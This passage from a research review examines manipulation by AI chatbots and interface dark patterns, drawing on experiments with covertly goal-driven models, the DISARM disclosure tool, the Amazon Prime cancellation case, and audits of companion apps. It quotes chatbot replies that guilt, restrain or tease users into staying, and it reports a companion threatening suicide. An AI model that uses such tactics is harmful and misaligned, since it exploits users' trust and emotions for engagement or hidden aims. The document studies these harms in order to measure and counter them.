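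To measure propensity, meaning how often the model used manipulative tactics, the researchers used another language model to check its replies for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other people or groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They had checked this method only for public policy, so they counted tactics only in that domain. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 percent of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent from the model given only a covert goal.

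| Domain | Strengthening an existing belief | Reversing a belief | Signing a petition or asking for advice | Spending money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models beat the cards, with no significant difference between them | Both models beat the cards, with no significant difference between them | Both models beat the cards, with no significant difference between them | No significant effect |
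| Finance | The model told to manipulate did best, then the other model, then the cards | Both models beat the cards, with no significant difference between them | No significant effect | Both models beat the cards, with no significant difference between them |
| Health | The model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards | The model told to manipulate beat the other model and the cards | No significant effect | No significant effect |

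In public policy, one model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the other but was not significantly more effective. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses such tactics doesn't reliably predict how effective it is, and that developers have to measure both. A company could miss a model that influences people without manipulative phrases if it only counted those phrases, or approve a model that constantly tries to frighten people and usually fails if it only measured changes in belief.

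The result does not show that manipulation doesn't work, because a difference may exist even if it fails to reach statistical significance. Instructions to manipulate did help the model in two cases, strengthening beliefs about investments and reversing beliefs about supplements. The researchers did not count tactics in either domain, so it isn't known how much the two models' behavior differed there.

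We learn even less about manipulation from the comparison with the cards. Cards can't answer questions or respond to objections, and the UK experiments found that conversation with an AI is considerably more persuasive than a text written by the same AI, so an honest chatbot might have beaten the cards too. The studies didn't test one, and every version of Gemini they did test had a covert goal, so the 8.8 percent also isn't an estimate of how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use.

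People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. Appeals to guilt and fear are easy to recognize as pressure, so people may have resisted them for that reason, a response known as reactance. Alternatively, the model may have turned to guilt after a person had already resisted. Testing these explanations against each other would require an experiment that assigns the tactics at random, and the researchers present the correlations as exploratory.

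Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, for example, they were more willing to sign, donate or ask for advice, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show that responses to the tasks as a whole differed by country, but not that people in one country are easier to manipulate. They are still a reason not to assume that a test in the US will predict results in India.

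The low stakes limit what the studies can show about outcome harm. Losing a dollar on an imaginary fund hardly hurts anyone, and a participant whom the model moved to the safer fund may even have made a better choice. The efficacy measure counts any movement towards the model's goal, so it is only a proxy for harm. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at significant harm, which an ethics committee would not let researchers cause. People may well guard their savings more carefully than a bonus, or they may be more vulnerable when frightened about real money. The studies also did not cover companionship, mental health or romance, where an adaptive system would have the most intimate information about its users.

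### Agents with hidden aims

Other randomized studies have given chatbots aims that conflict with the user's interests. Sabour and colleagues found that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when they weren't told which tactics to use (reported in Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*). This agrees with the DeepMind result that a covert goal can be enough.

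*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's aim but kept its tactics the same. Participants asked for everyday advice, and the chatbot secretly guided them towards either a harmful aim or a beneficial one, such as healthier ways of coping. It was instructed to make the option it was promoting seem the best and to return to it whenever the user suggested something else. Smith and colleagues report that the harmful aims produced the largest changes in belief. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, the chatbot was also manipulating people when its aim was beneficial.

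### Showing users the tactics

Telling people about manipulation might protect them if it depends on their not noticing it, but simple disclosures have a poor record. One example is the iPhone experiment, in which people knew that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But such a label doesn't tell people what the message is meant to achieve or how.

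Smith and colleagues tested a much more specific disclosure, an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot may be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply shows the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and explains how the tactic may work on the user and what hidden aim it may serve.

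In the experiment, 488 people in the US asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people with money questions towards risky decisions. About half of them saw the disclosures. They moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't see the disclosures, a reduction of 78 percent. Those who saw the disclosures also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical.

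The reduction was impressively large, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the interface caused it. The comparison group received no warning, so the opening notice alone may have caused much of the reduction. The researchers had also picked topics on which similar chatbots had been especially effective and participants were unsure of their views, which left plenty of room for an effect. They didn't test the interface on an honest chatbot, so it isn't known whether mistaken tags would put people off good advice.

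People rarely used the disclosures to confront the chatbot, challenging its motives in fewer than 5 percent of their messages. In 28 percent they disputed what it had said, for instance by asking for evidence or explaining why the advice didn't fit their circumstances, and in about 40 percent they offered no resistance. People who offered no resistance in more of their messages tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim. This correlation doesn't show that resisting reduced the chatbot's influence, because people who found the advice convincing would have had less reason to argue.

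The most serious obstacle to using DISARM in practice is that its interface took its tags from a plan the researchers had the chatbot make before each reply, not from the conversation itself. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. An outside developer therefore could not yet build a reliable version for someone else's chatbot without access to its plans, and a company that wanted to manipulate its users would have no reason to share them.

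## Dark-pattern research on friction and pressure

Outsiders can observe dark patterns more easily than a chatbot's plans, because anyone can visit a website and try to cancel a subscription. Researchers have cataloged these designs for more than a decade and have tested many of them in randomized experiments. Nearly all of this work concerns fixed designs, which treat every visitor alike, but it still provides the most direct evidence on friction and pressure, which an adaptive system can vary from person to person.

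### The term and the taxonomies

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for tricks that lead people to buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. His online list of them later included "confirmshaming", which means wording a refusal so that people feel ashamed to choose it. A typical example is a pop-up that closes only when the user clicks a button labeled "No thanks, I hate saving money."

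Academics and regulators then wrote lists of their own, often giving a new name to a design that already had one. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merges ten of these lists, with 245 entries in total, into five broad strategies that contain about sixty more specific patterns. The examples below come from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), a study of shopping websites.

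| Strategy | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes an action harder than it needs to be | A shop's members have to phone customer service to cancel |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would change the person's choice | A florist adds a $3.99 greeting card to the order of a customer who asked for none |
| Interface interference | Gives some options more prominence than others, or confuses people about them | A garden shop grays out the option to refuse marketing, so that it looks disabled although it works |
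| Forced action | Requires an extra or unrelated step before the person can go on | A shop makes customers create an account to complete a task |
| Social engineering | Exploits social norms and mental shortcuts | A clothing site announces recent sales to buyers whose names it has made up |

Obstruction is a form of friction, and much of social engineering is pressure, but classifications vary between researchers and have changed over time. Mathur and colleagues put confirmshaming under misdirection, along with confusing wording and visual tricks, while Gray and colleagues count it as social engineering. Nagging, which means repeatedly interrupting someone with the same request, was once a separate strategy and is now classed as a kind of forced action.

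A more important disagreement is about intent. Gray and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern if it impairs people's ability to make free and informed choices, whatever the designer intended. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it hard for them to express their preferences. If a bandit algorithm finds by trial and error that a confusing layout sells more, the layout is a dark pattern by the first definition, but it may not be one by the second until someone at the company notices why it works.

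### Counting them

Mathur and colleagues made the first large count of dark patterns. They wrote a program that imitated a shopper on about 53,000 product pages from 11,286 English-language shopping sites. It picked a size and color, put the item in the cart and went to the checkout, saving the text along the way. Software then grouped similar messages, and the researchers looked through the groups for dark patterns.

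"Dark Patterns at Scale," a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping websites, found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11 percent. Popular sites were more likely to have them. About four in five instances were messages about low stock, deadlines, or what other customers were supposedly doing. To check whether such messages were true, the researchers had a program revisit the sites every four hours for five days. Of 393 countdown timers, 157 were deceptive, because the clock restarted with the same offer or the offer remained after the deadline. Some shops had bought these features from outside companies. The study identified 22 such suppliers, two of which openly advertised practices that make deceptive messages possible.

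Mathur and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their program read only text, so it missed most tricks that depend on color or layout, and in a test on 100 product pages it reached the checkout on 66. It was also much better suited to finding pressure than friction. Any visitor can see a low-stock message, but finding out how hard a service is to leave requires trying to leave it, and the program never signed up for a service. It found 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel, and the real number was probably a good deal higher.

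To measure friction, a person or a program has to go through the whole procedure. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) audited the privacy and safety settings that social media companies offer teenagers, and counted the clicks needed for tasks such as downloading one's data. *A Necessary Evil* (2026) describes an expert evaluation of teen accounts on four platforms. Every privacy and safety task involved dark patterns on at least one platform, and deleting an account and managing notifications were among the worst for friction.

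A language model can do some of the work of finding dark patterns. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built an agent that tries to find out how people can request their own data from companies that trade in personal information. They collected 456 of these companies' websites and had people check 100 by hand for comparison. Single screenshots would have missed much of what they were looking for, because each page might look harmless alone. In one example, a privacy policy promises that people can apply by email or web form, but it gives no email address, and the only working link is labeled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information." The agent detected several kinds of obstruction well, but it had trouble judging how prominent things looked on the screen. It was also often stopped by tests meant to keep out bots, which are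 a form of friction with a legitimate purpose.

### What the designs do to people

A crawl can show how common a design is, but not whether it works. Companies might use countdown timers simply because their competitors do. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested a set of dark patterns on large samples of American adults, weighted to resemble the population.

Participants answered questions about their views on privacy. A screen then told them that they had a heightened concern about privacy, that the researchers had identified them from their IP address and phone number, and that they were now enrolled in a data-protection plan. The plan would cost money after a free trial, but they could decline it. None of this was true, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake.

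The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, people chose between accepting, which was marked as recommended, and "Other options". Those who picked "Other options" had to confirm that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version began the same way, then showed those who still refused up to three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown before they could move on. A last prompt asked whether they were sure, and answering "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

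Strahilevitz (2022), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a talk with the same title as the paper, gives these results.

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | Not applicable | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

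The mild version more than doubled acceptance and provoked almost no anger. Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns more insidious because customers who don't notice or mind a design will not punish the company for it. The aggressive version increased acceptance further but drove some people away. It worsened the mood only of people who declined, while those who accepted felt no worse than people who accepted in the control group.

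A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested the tactics separately. The most revealing result came from a trick question: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of those who saw it answered yes and so accepted the plan, but only half of these people said afterwards that they had accepted it. People who buy something without realizing it have not been persuaded. A higher acceptance rate alone wouldn't prove that the design harmed anyone, because a good explanation of the plan would raise acceptance too.

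Price made little difference to how many people accepted. At $8.99 a month 19.8 percent did, and at $38.99 17.3 percent did, a gap that could be due to chance. Strahilevitz concludes that dark patterns matter far more than price. But the first month was free, and nearly three quarters of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it, so many may have expected never to pay the price. He suspects that fewer would have cancelled than their answers suggested.

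### Who gives in

In both experiments, dark patterns had more effect on people with less education. In the second, acceptance among those with no more than a high school diploma rose from 7.2 percent in the control group to 17.8 percent with dark patterns. Among people with a college degree, it rose from 17.8 to 22 percent. The less educated group started out warier of the offer, and dark patterns removed most of that wariness, though the group still accepted less often than graduates. In the first experiment, once the researchers had controlled for income and other characteristics, education made a significant difference only with the mild version, and the aggressive version worked on people of all kinds.

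A newer study, *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on how far such categories help. It found that people in every group were susceptible, with only weak evidence that income, education or age changed this much. It also found that dark patterns work best when the user doesn't have to do anything further, as when a shop has already stored the customer's card. However, an experiment by Koh and Seah, cited in *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), found that countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older people. These studies tested different tactics and products, so they may all be right about the designs they tested, but none of them supports a single scale of gullibility.

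### Friction in everyday browsing

Survey participants want to finish and collect their payment, so a ten-second delay may annoy them more or less than it would at home. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) avoided this problem by giving people a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw while browsing. Without any dark pattern, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind one more click increased acceptance more than any other design, and purely visual changes had smaller effects.

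In a study of cookie banners by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, removing the opt-out button from the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. People probably don't look for an option that isn't in front of them, or they assume that finding it will take longer than it does. The extra click takes only about a second, and few people seem likely to value their privacy at less than that. In either case, the effort people expect matters more than the effort the design requires, which is a reason to be careful with audits that only count clicks.

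### Designs that a model writes

Language models can now both find dark patterns and produce them. Guo and colleagues used one to write code that inserts dark patterns into live pages, then had 29 people carry out tasks on 55 real consumer websites. Most participants did not realize that the researchers had added anything. Participants avoided preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided confirmshaming, forced actions, fake social proof and misleading visual emphasis more than 85 percent of the time. Five AI agents that operate a browser for a user had broadly similar results.

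The contrast fits Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding about mild designs, because the designs that succeeded are ones people can miss, while confirmshaming only works on people who read it. With 29 participants, the exact rates are uncertain. The participants were also doing an assigned task on a stranger's instructions, so they had less reason to feel ashamed than people refusing for themselves.

The model in this experiment was instructed to deceive. Guo and colleagues also cite work by Krauß and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 for ordinary websites and found that it consistently included dark patterns without being asked to and without warning the developer. It probably learned them from the web, where they are common. A small shop that generates its checkout page this way could end up with insurance preselected for its customers, even though no one at the shop decided to do that.

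*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how people, browser agents, and agents supervised by a person responded to 16 dark patterns. People gave in through habit and mental shortcuts. Agents often failed to notice a dark pattern, and when they did notice, they tended to put finishing the task first. Supervision helped, but supervisors concentrated on some parts of the screen and overlooked others. The study also shows how hard friction is to score. When the dark pattern consists of added steps, a participant who completes the task anyway is counted as having avoided it, so the score ignores the time and effort those steps took.

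### Cancelling Amazon Prime

The best-documented case of commercial friction is the process for cancelling Amazon Prime, a paid membership that includes fast delivery and video streaming. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. According to the complaint, customers could join with one or two clicks, while cancelling online took six clicks over four pages that offered fifteen options. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

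A member first had to find the Prime page through the account menu. The complaint describes what followed.

| Page | What the member found | How to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Prime membership page | A button for managing the membership, which opened a menu | Choose to end the membership, which did not yet end it |
| First cancellation page | A look back at the Prime services the member had used, with links to deals, videos and music that led out of the process | Ignore the links and the offers to keep the membership or get a reminder later, and choose to continue |
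| Second cancellation page | Other ways to pay, such as yearly instead of monthly, and discounts for students and people on government assistance | Choose to continue again |
| Third cancellation page | More alternatives, such as pausing the membership | Choose the option that actually ended it |

These pages use several of the five strategies. The extra pages are obstruction, and the links that led members away are arguably interface interference. People also ordinarily expect a button for ending a membership to end it, but this one only opened another page. Yet little on the pages was false, and members could still cancel. Strahilevitz points out that obstruction and nagging rarely involve fraud, so a rule that prohibits only deception would not cover them.

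Amazon simplified the process for cancelling Prime in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued, and denied breaking the law. The case went to trial in September 2025 and the two sides settled within days. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also has to show a clear button for declining Prime and let members cancel by the same method they used to join, without making this difficult, costly or time-consuming.

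The 35 million figure cannot be used to estimate how many people the cancellation pages kept subscribed against their will, because the refunds also cover people who joined without meaning to. The settlement also does not separate members who gave up in frustration from members who were glad to be shown the cheaper plan. Only an experiment that randomly gave some members a shorter cancellation process could separate the two groups.

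### Delays that help

Amazon's pages could be described as a chance to think again, and some friction does give people that chance. Chen and Schmidt call one kind "saving me from myself". It is meant for people in a "hot" state who are about to do something they would regret once they cooled down, and it uses timeouts, waiting periods or a second person's approval. Another kind interrupts people acting on autopilot. One of Chen and Schmidt's examples is a box that prompts people to reflect for a moment before quitting an application, and it might look just like a page from Iliad.

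Friction can also steer people toward protecting their privacy. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* reports an experiment that reversed the usual cookie banner by making refusal the default or making it harder to agree. Both changes made people substantially more likely to refuse, while making the refusal button more attractive had no notable effect. The reversed banner gave visitors no better reason to refuse than the usual banner gives them to agree, though people who care about privacy may welcome the result.

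So it is better to start by asking whose goal a delay serves, because the technique alone doesn't determine whether the delay is acceptable. A waiting period before a large purchase protects the buyer's money and somewhat reduces the seller's sales. Iliad's extra pages helped the seller keep income from people who had already decided to leave. Pressure often works by removing a delay that people would have chosen for themselves. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (2022) describes a shopper who sees that only a few pairs of shoes remain and fears they will be gone if she stops to consider whether she can afford them.

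Companies can nearly always name some customer who benefits, though, so it helps to have a test that doesn't depend on their stated motives. Strahilevitz proposes symmetry. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when people decline a service, it should ask the same of people who accept, and if it keeps nagging those who turned location tracking off, it should nag those who turned it on just as often. The FTC had similarly said in 2021 that cancelling a subscription should be at least as easy as joining. Amazon would clearly have failed the symmetry test, because it did not ask people who were about to join to review their spending first.

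The symmetry test can wrongly flag a design or wrongly pass one. Deleting ten years of photographs ought to take more steps than opening an account, because the deletion is irreversible. A company should also check who is asking before it hands over personal data, though Sun and colleagues treat such checks as hard cases because the same form can be a safeguard on one site and a needless barrier on another. Strahilevitz also allows designers to obstruct options that few people want. A gym that took two weeks to process either an enrollment or a cancellation would pass the test but still waste everyone's time.

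The hardest cases involve people who want friction. A gambler might ask a betting site to make her wait 24 hours whenever she tries to raise her spending limit. If she could switch the delay off at once, it would be useless when she needed it. Like someone who signs a commitment contract, she chose the obstacle herself, and she can get past it by waiting a day. The members who went through Iliad, Amazon's cancellation process, had not chosen its obstacles. Amazon could have given them the same information on one page, with the cheaper plans next to a button that ended the membership.

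### From fixed designs to personal ones

None of the experiments described above adjusted a design to the person looking at it. Gray and colleagues list "personalization" as a dark pattern, under social engineering. They took it from a report by the UK's competition regulator and list no specific patterns under it.

Researchers have measured that small amounts of friction change many people's choices, that some designs do so without causing resentment, and that people differ in how they respond. The claim that a system could learn these differences well enough to exploit them is an inference. Farronato and colleagues come closest to testing it. Their extension showed the same person different banners over time, much as a micro-randomised trial does with health messages, and they set out to study how the effects vary between individuals. An adaptive system would need this kind of data. But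 their extension kept choosing banners at random, so the experiment can't show how much a system would gain by acting on what it learned.

Existing results suggest why a company might want to adapt dark patterns to each person. Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive design won more acceptances than the mild one but made people angry, and the anger came from those who refused. A company that shows everyone the same screens has to weigh the extra acceptances against the anger. If it could predict who would give in, it could show the aggressive screens only to them and let the others refuse without that pressure.

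Suppose 100 people try to cancel a subscription. A fixed design that shows everyone three extra pages makes 30 of them give up, while the other 70 cancel anyway and ten of those complain. A system that predicted perfectly would show the pages only to the 30, and keep them all without any complaints. Real predictions would be much worse, and nobody has published an estimate of how much worse. Age and education seem to be poor predictors, if Zac and colleagues are right. A person's current state may be a better predictor. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research in which fatigue and impulsivity made dark patterns more effective, but nobody in these studies estimated a user's fatigue and then chose the number of pages to match.

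In the same example, a researcher testing the cancellation process is determined to finish, so the system would probably count her among the 70 and give her the short exit. Mathur and colleagues ran their crawler from one university campus, and Sun and colleagues had one person in California try all 100 sites in their manual check. Both methods are reasonable if a site treats everyone alike. To detect personalized friction, auditors would need either access to the company's records or many accounts with different histories, including some that behave like tired people who give up easily.

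According to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024), much of what design experiments reveal stays with the firms that run them. Some of these firms may know exactly how much a third extra page changes users' behavior at eleven at night, and which users it affects, but the published research doesn't yet show whether they do.

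## Audits of companion apps and chatbots

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people keep talking. Outsiders can't see how the companies train or instruct these chatbots, but they can open an account and record the chatbots' replies.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They searched chat logs for goodbyes, said goodbye to six apps 200 times each, and tested some of the apps' replies in three experiments with about 3,500 people in total.

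### Saying goodbye to an app

Chatbot users often say when they are about to leave, which companies want to know and software usually has to infer from indirect signs. De Freitas and colleagues looked for 60 ways of saying goodbye, including abbreviations such as "gtg" (got to go), in three sets of conversations. They found one in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been on the web since 2008, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. The third set came from an earlier experiment in which people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, and 11.8 percent of its 2,198 conversations contained a goodbye.

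Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and the rate passed 50 percent in some of the longest. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more involved users are especially likely to signal that they are leaving. Length alone may explain part of the pattern, because the software counted a match anywhere in a conversation, and longer conversations have more text to match. None of the three datasets came from the large commercial apps that the researchers later audited, so the rate on those apps could be quite different.

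A goodbye is still an unusually good signal for an adaptive system. The system can detect it without a sensor and with little interpretation, while the user is still there to read a reply.

### The audit

For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages about everyday matters with each companion app. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of them read each app's reply and judged whether it was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost perfectly.

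The five commercial apps used at least one manipulative tactic in 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37 percent. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, the sixth app, used none. The researchers sorted the tactics into six kinds, and some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Replies, out of 374 |
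|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that the user is supposed to answer before going | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying, such as a secret or a selfie | 58 |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to leave | 50 |
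| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 12 |

No real user was leaving in these conversations, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The conversations were also very short, and each began with a new account or a fresh chat, so the apps had little or no history with the user. This suggests that the behavior is a default and doesn't depend on a long relationship. It also means the audit can't show whether an app adapts its replies to a user over time. An app could learn that one user always stays to hear a secret while another stays to comfort it, and an auditor who starts afresh each time wouldn't detect this.

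On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, which also complicates the findings. Character.ai advertises millions of characters made by its users, and some people presumably want a jealous or possessive one. A character that grabs the user's arm may be playing the part its creator wrote. This explanation works less well for Replika, where the researchers set up a new companion for each conversation and still found a tactic in almost a third of replies.

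De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as evidence that an app's purpose shapes its behavior. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. But it is only one app, and it differs from the others in more than its business model. It does show that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

### What the replies do to people

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion chatbot called Jessie on GPT-4. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes. The software then told them their required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit, such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Participants could then press a button to end the conversation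 or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a single goodbye and the reply to it in an invented app, then answered questions that included how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the averages from the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
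|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye. The most effective message was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues say that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the averages in the table give a ratio closer to 16. The ratio is large mainly because hardly anyone writes anything after a plain goodbye. The hint gained Jessie about three and a half more messages, of fewer than five words each, and 82 more seconds.

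That would hardly matter to one person on one evening, but it could matter a good deal to a company with millions of conversations a day or to a user who experiences it every night. The experiment covered only one session, so it did not test repeated exposure.

The setting also differed from ordinary use in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Participants said goodbye because the software prompted them to, and may not have wanted to leave. On the other hand, they had a reason to go because they had finished the work they were paid for. Some may have thought that answering Jessie was part of the task. The two kinds of message also differed in more than emotional tone, because a hint of something unsaid invites at least one more reply and "take care" does not.

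### Curiosity, anger and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people stayed because they were enjoying themselves, which would make the replies look less like manipulation. They asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of each effect a particular feeling explained. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every tactic, but not why they spent longer, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated replies.

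The absence of guilt is surprising, since several of the messages seem written to cause it. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people feel guilty mainly towards those they are close to, and that fifteen minutes is too short to become close to a chatbot. Guilt could therefore have a much stronger effect on someone who has had the same companion for a year.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, repeated the comparison between the plain goodbye and the hint after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after both. It raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. But in the mediation analysis, curiosity accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about a quarter of an extra message. If the hint had roughly the same total effect as in the main experiment, reported curiosity explains a small part of it.

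Politeness may also help explain why people kept writing after saying they were leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. In 75 percent of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43 percent they were polite, in 31 percent they were curious, and in 15 percent they objected. Even when the chatbot, Jessie, wrote that it had grabbed the person's arm, 44 percent were polite, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. Others were less gentle. One wrote, "I'm leaving now, you're going to stop existing lol", after Jessie said it existed solely for them.

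Some of the engagement the study measured was people saying goodbye a second time. After the chatbot replied that they were leaving too soon or hurting it, participants sent just under one message on average, which a single polite sentence would account for. De Freitas and colleagues point out that each such message still gives the app another chance to draw the user back in. One participant kept reassuring a chatbot named Jessie through several rounds of pleading.

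### The tactic that costs a company least

The last column of the table matters most to a company. Claims of neglect and physical restraint made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others about the app and to think it deserved to be sued. People who read the hint were no more inclined to do any of these than people who read the plain goodbye.

If a developer rewarded a system for every extra message and penalized it for annoying users so much that they leave, a system that learned from these results would settle on the hint. In these data, the hint has the most messages and the lowest intention to quit, so it would score highest however heavy the penalty. The penalty would eliminate the pleading and the grabbing but leave the hint, the most effective tactic. Similarly, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that mild dark patterns sold far more data-protection plans than a neutral screen and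 made almost nobody angry.

In an interview for Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people "are actually not very good at detecting" manipulation of this kind. His data support a slightly weaker claim. Readers rated all five tactics, including the hint, as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, so they noticed something, but they didn't hold it against the app. They were also bystanders who read one line of text and answered a question about manipulation. A user in the middle of a conversation has less reason to think about manipulation and may well notice less.

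Manipulation seems to influence people less when they notice it. In a 2026 talk, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which has the same title as the paper, De Freitas reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they perceive a manipulative intent. This agrees with the DISARM experiment, in which labeling a chatbot's tactics greatly reduced its influence.

The definitions of manipulation classify the hint differently, much as they did the shamed meal. The hint makes no threat and causes little discomfort, so it barely counts as pressure. If the chatbot does have something interesting to say, the hint is not clearly trickery either. It fits Klenk's account if the app hints at secrets because hints keep people talking, but showing this would require knowing why the app sends them.

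### Where the replies come from

The audit recorded what the apps wrote but contains no evidence about what caused them to write it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training for engagement or side effects of other training, and whether the designers know how common such replies are.

The study's results give some reason to doubt that companies had carefully optimized these replies. The apps' two most common tactics, premature exit and emotional neglect, were the least effective at keeping people chatting in the experiment, and neglect also made people want to quit. A company that had tested farewells on its users would probably have ended up with more hints and fewer pleas. The pleas may instead come from fiction, which language models learn from and in which lovers often beg each other to stay. Training on user ratings could strengthen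 this tendency if some users give higher ratings to a companion that seems sorry to see them go.

The source of the behavior makes little difference to users, but it affects the remedy. A company can quickly delete an instruction that causes the behavior, but behavior learned in training may persist even if the model is instructed to stop.

The experiments also included only adults. *Supplementary Report* (2026), a Virginia state report on chatbots, cites a survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers said they used chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues say further research should prioritize adolescents, who may be more open to emotional influence.

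### Months with one companion

An audit that ends after five messages can't test the situations in which guilt would be most effective. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion at some time between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a conversation at bedtime. The excerpts preserve the companion's exact words, which people rarely remember accurately.

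The companions coaxed users into further conversation, claimed to need their care, and pushed the relationship forward unprompted. Some started unwanted sexual exchanges or begged for love. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. This threat uses the same method as Klenk's bad cook, who says he will hurt himself unless his wife eats his food, and is very different from a chatbot mentioning a selfie.

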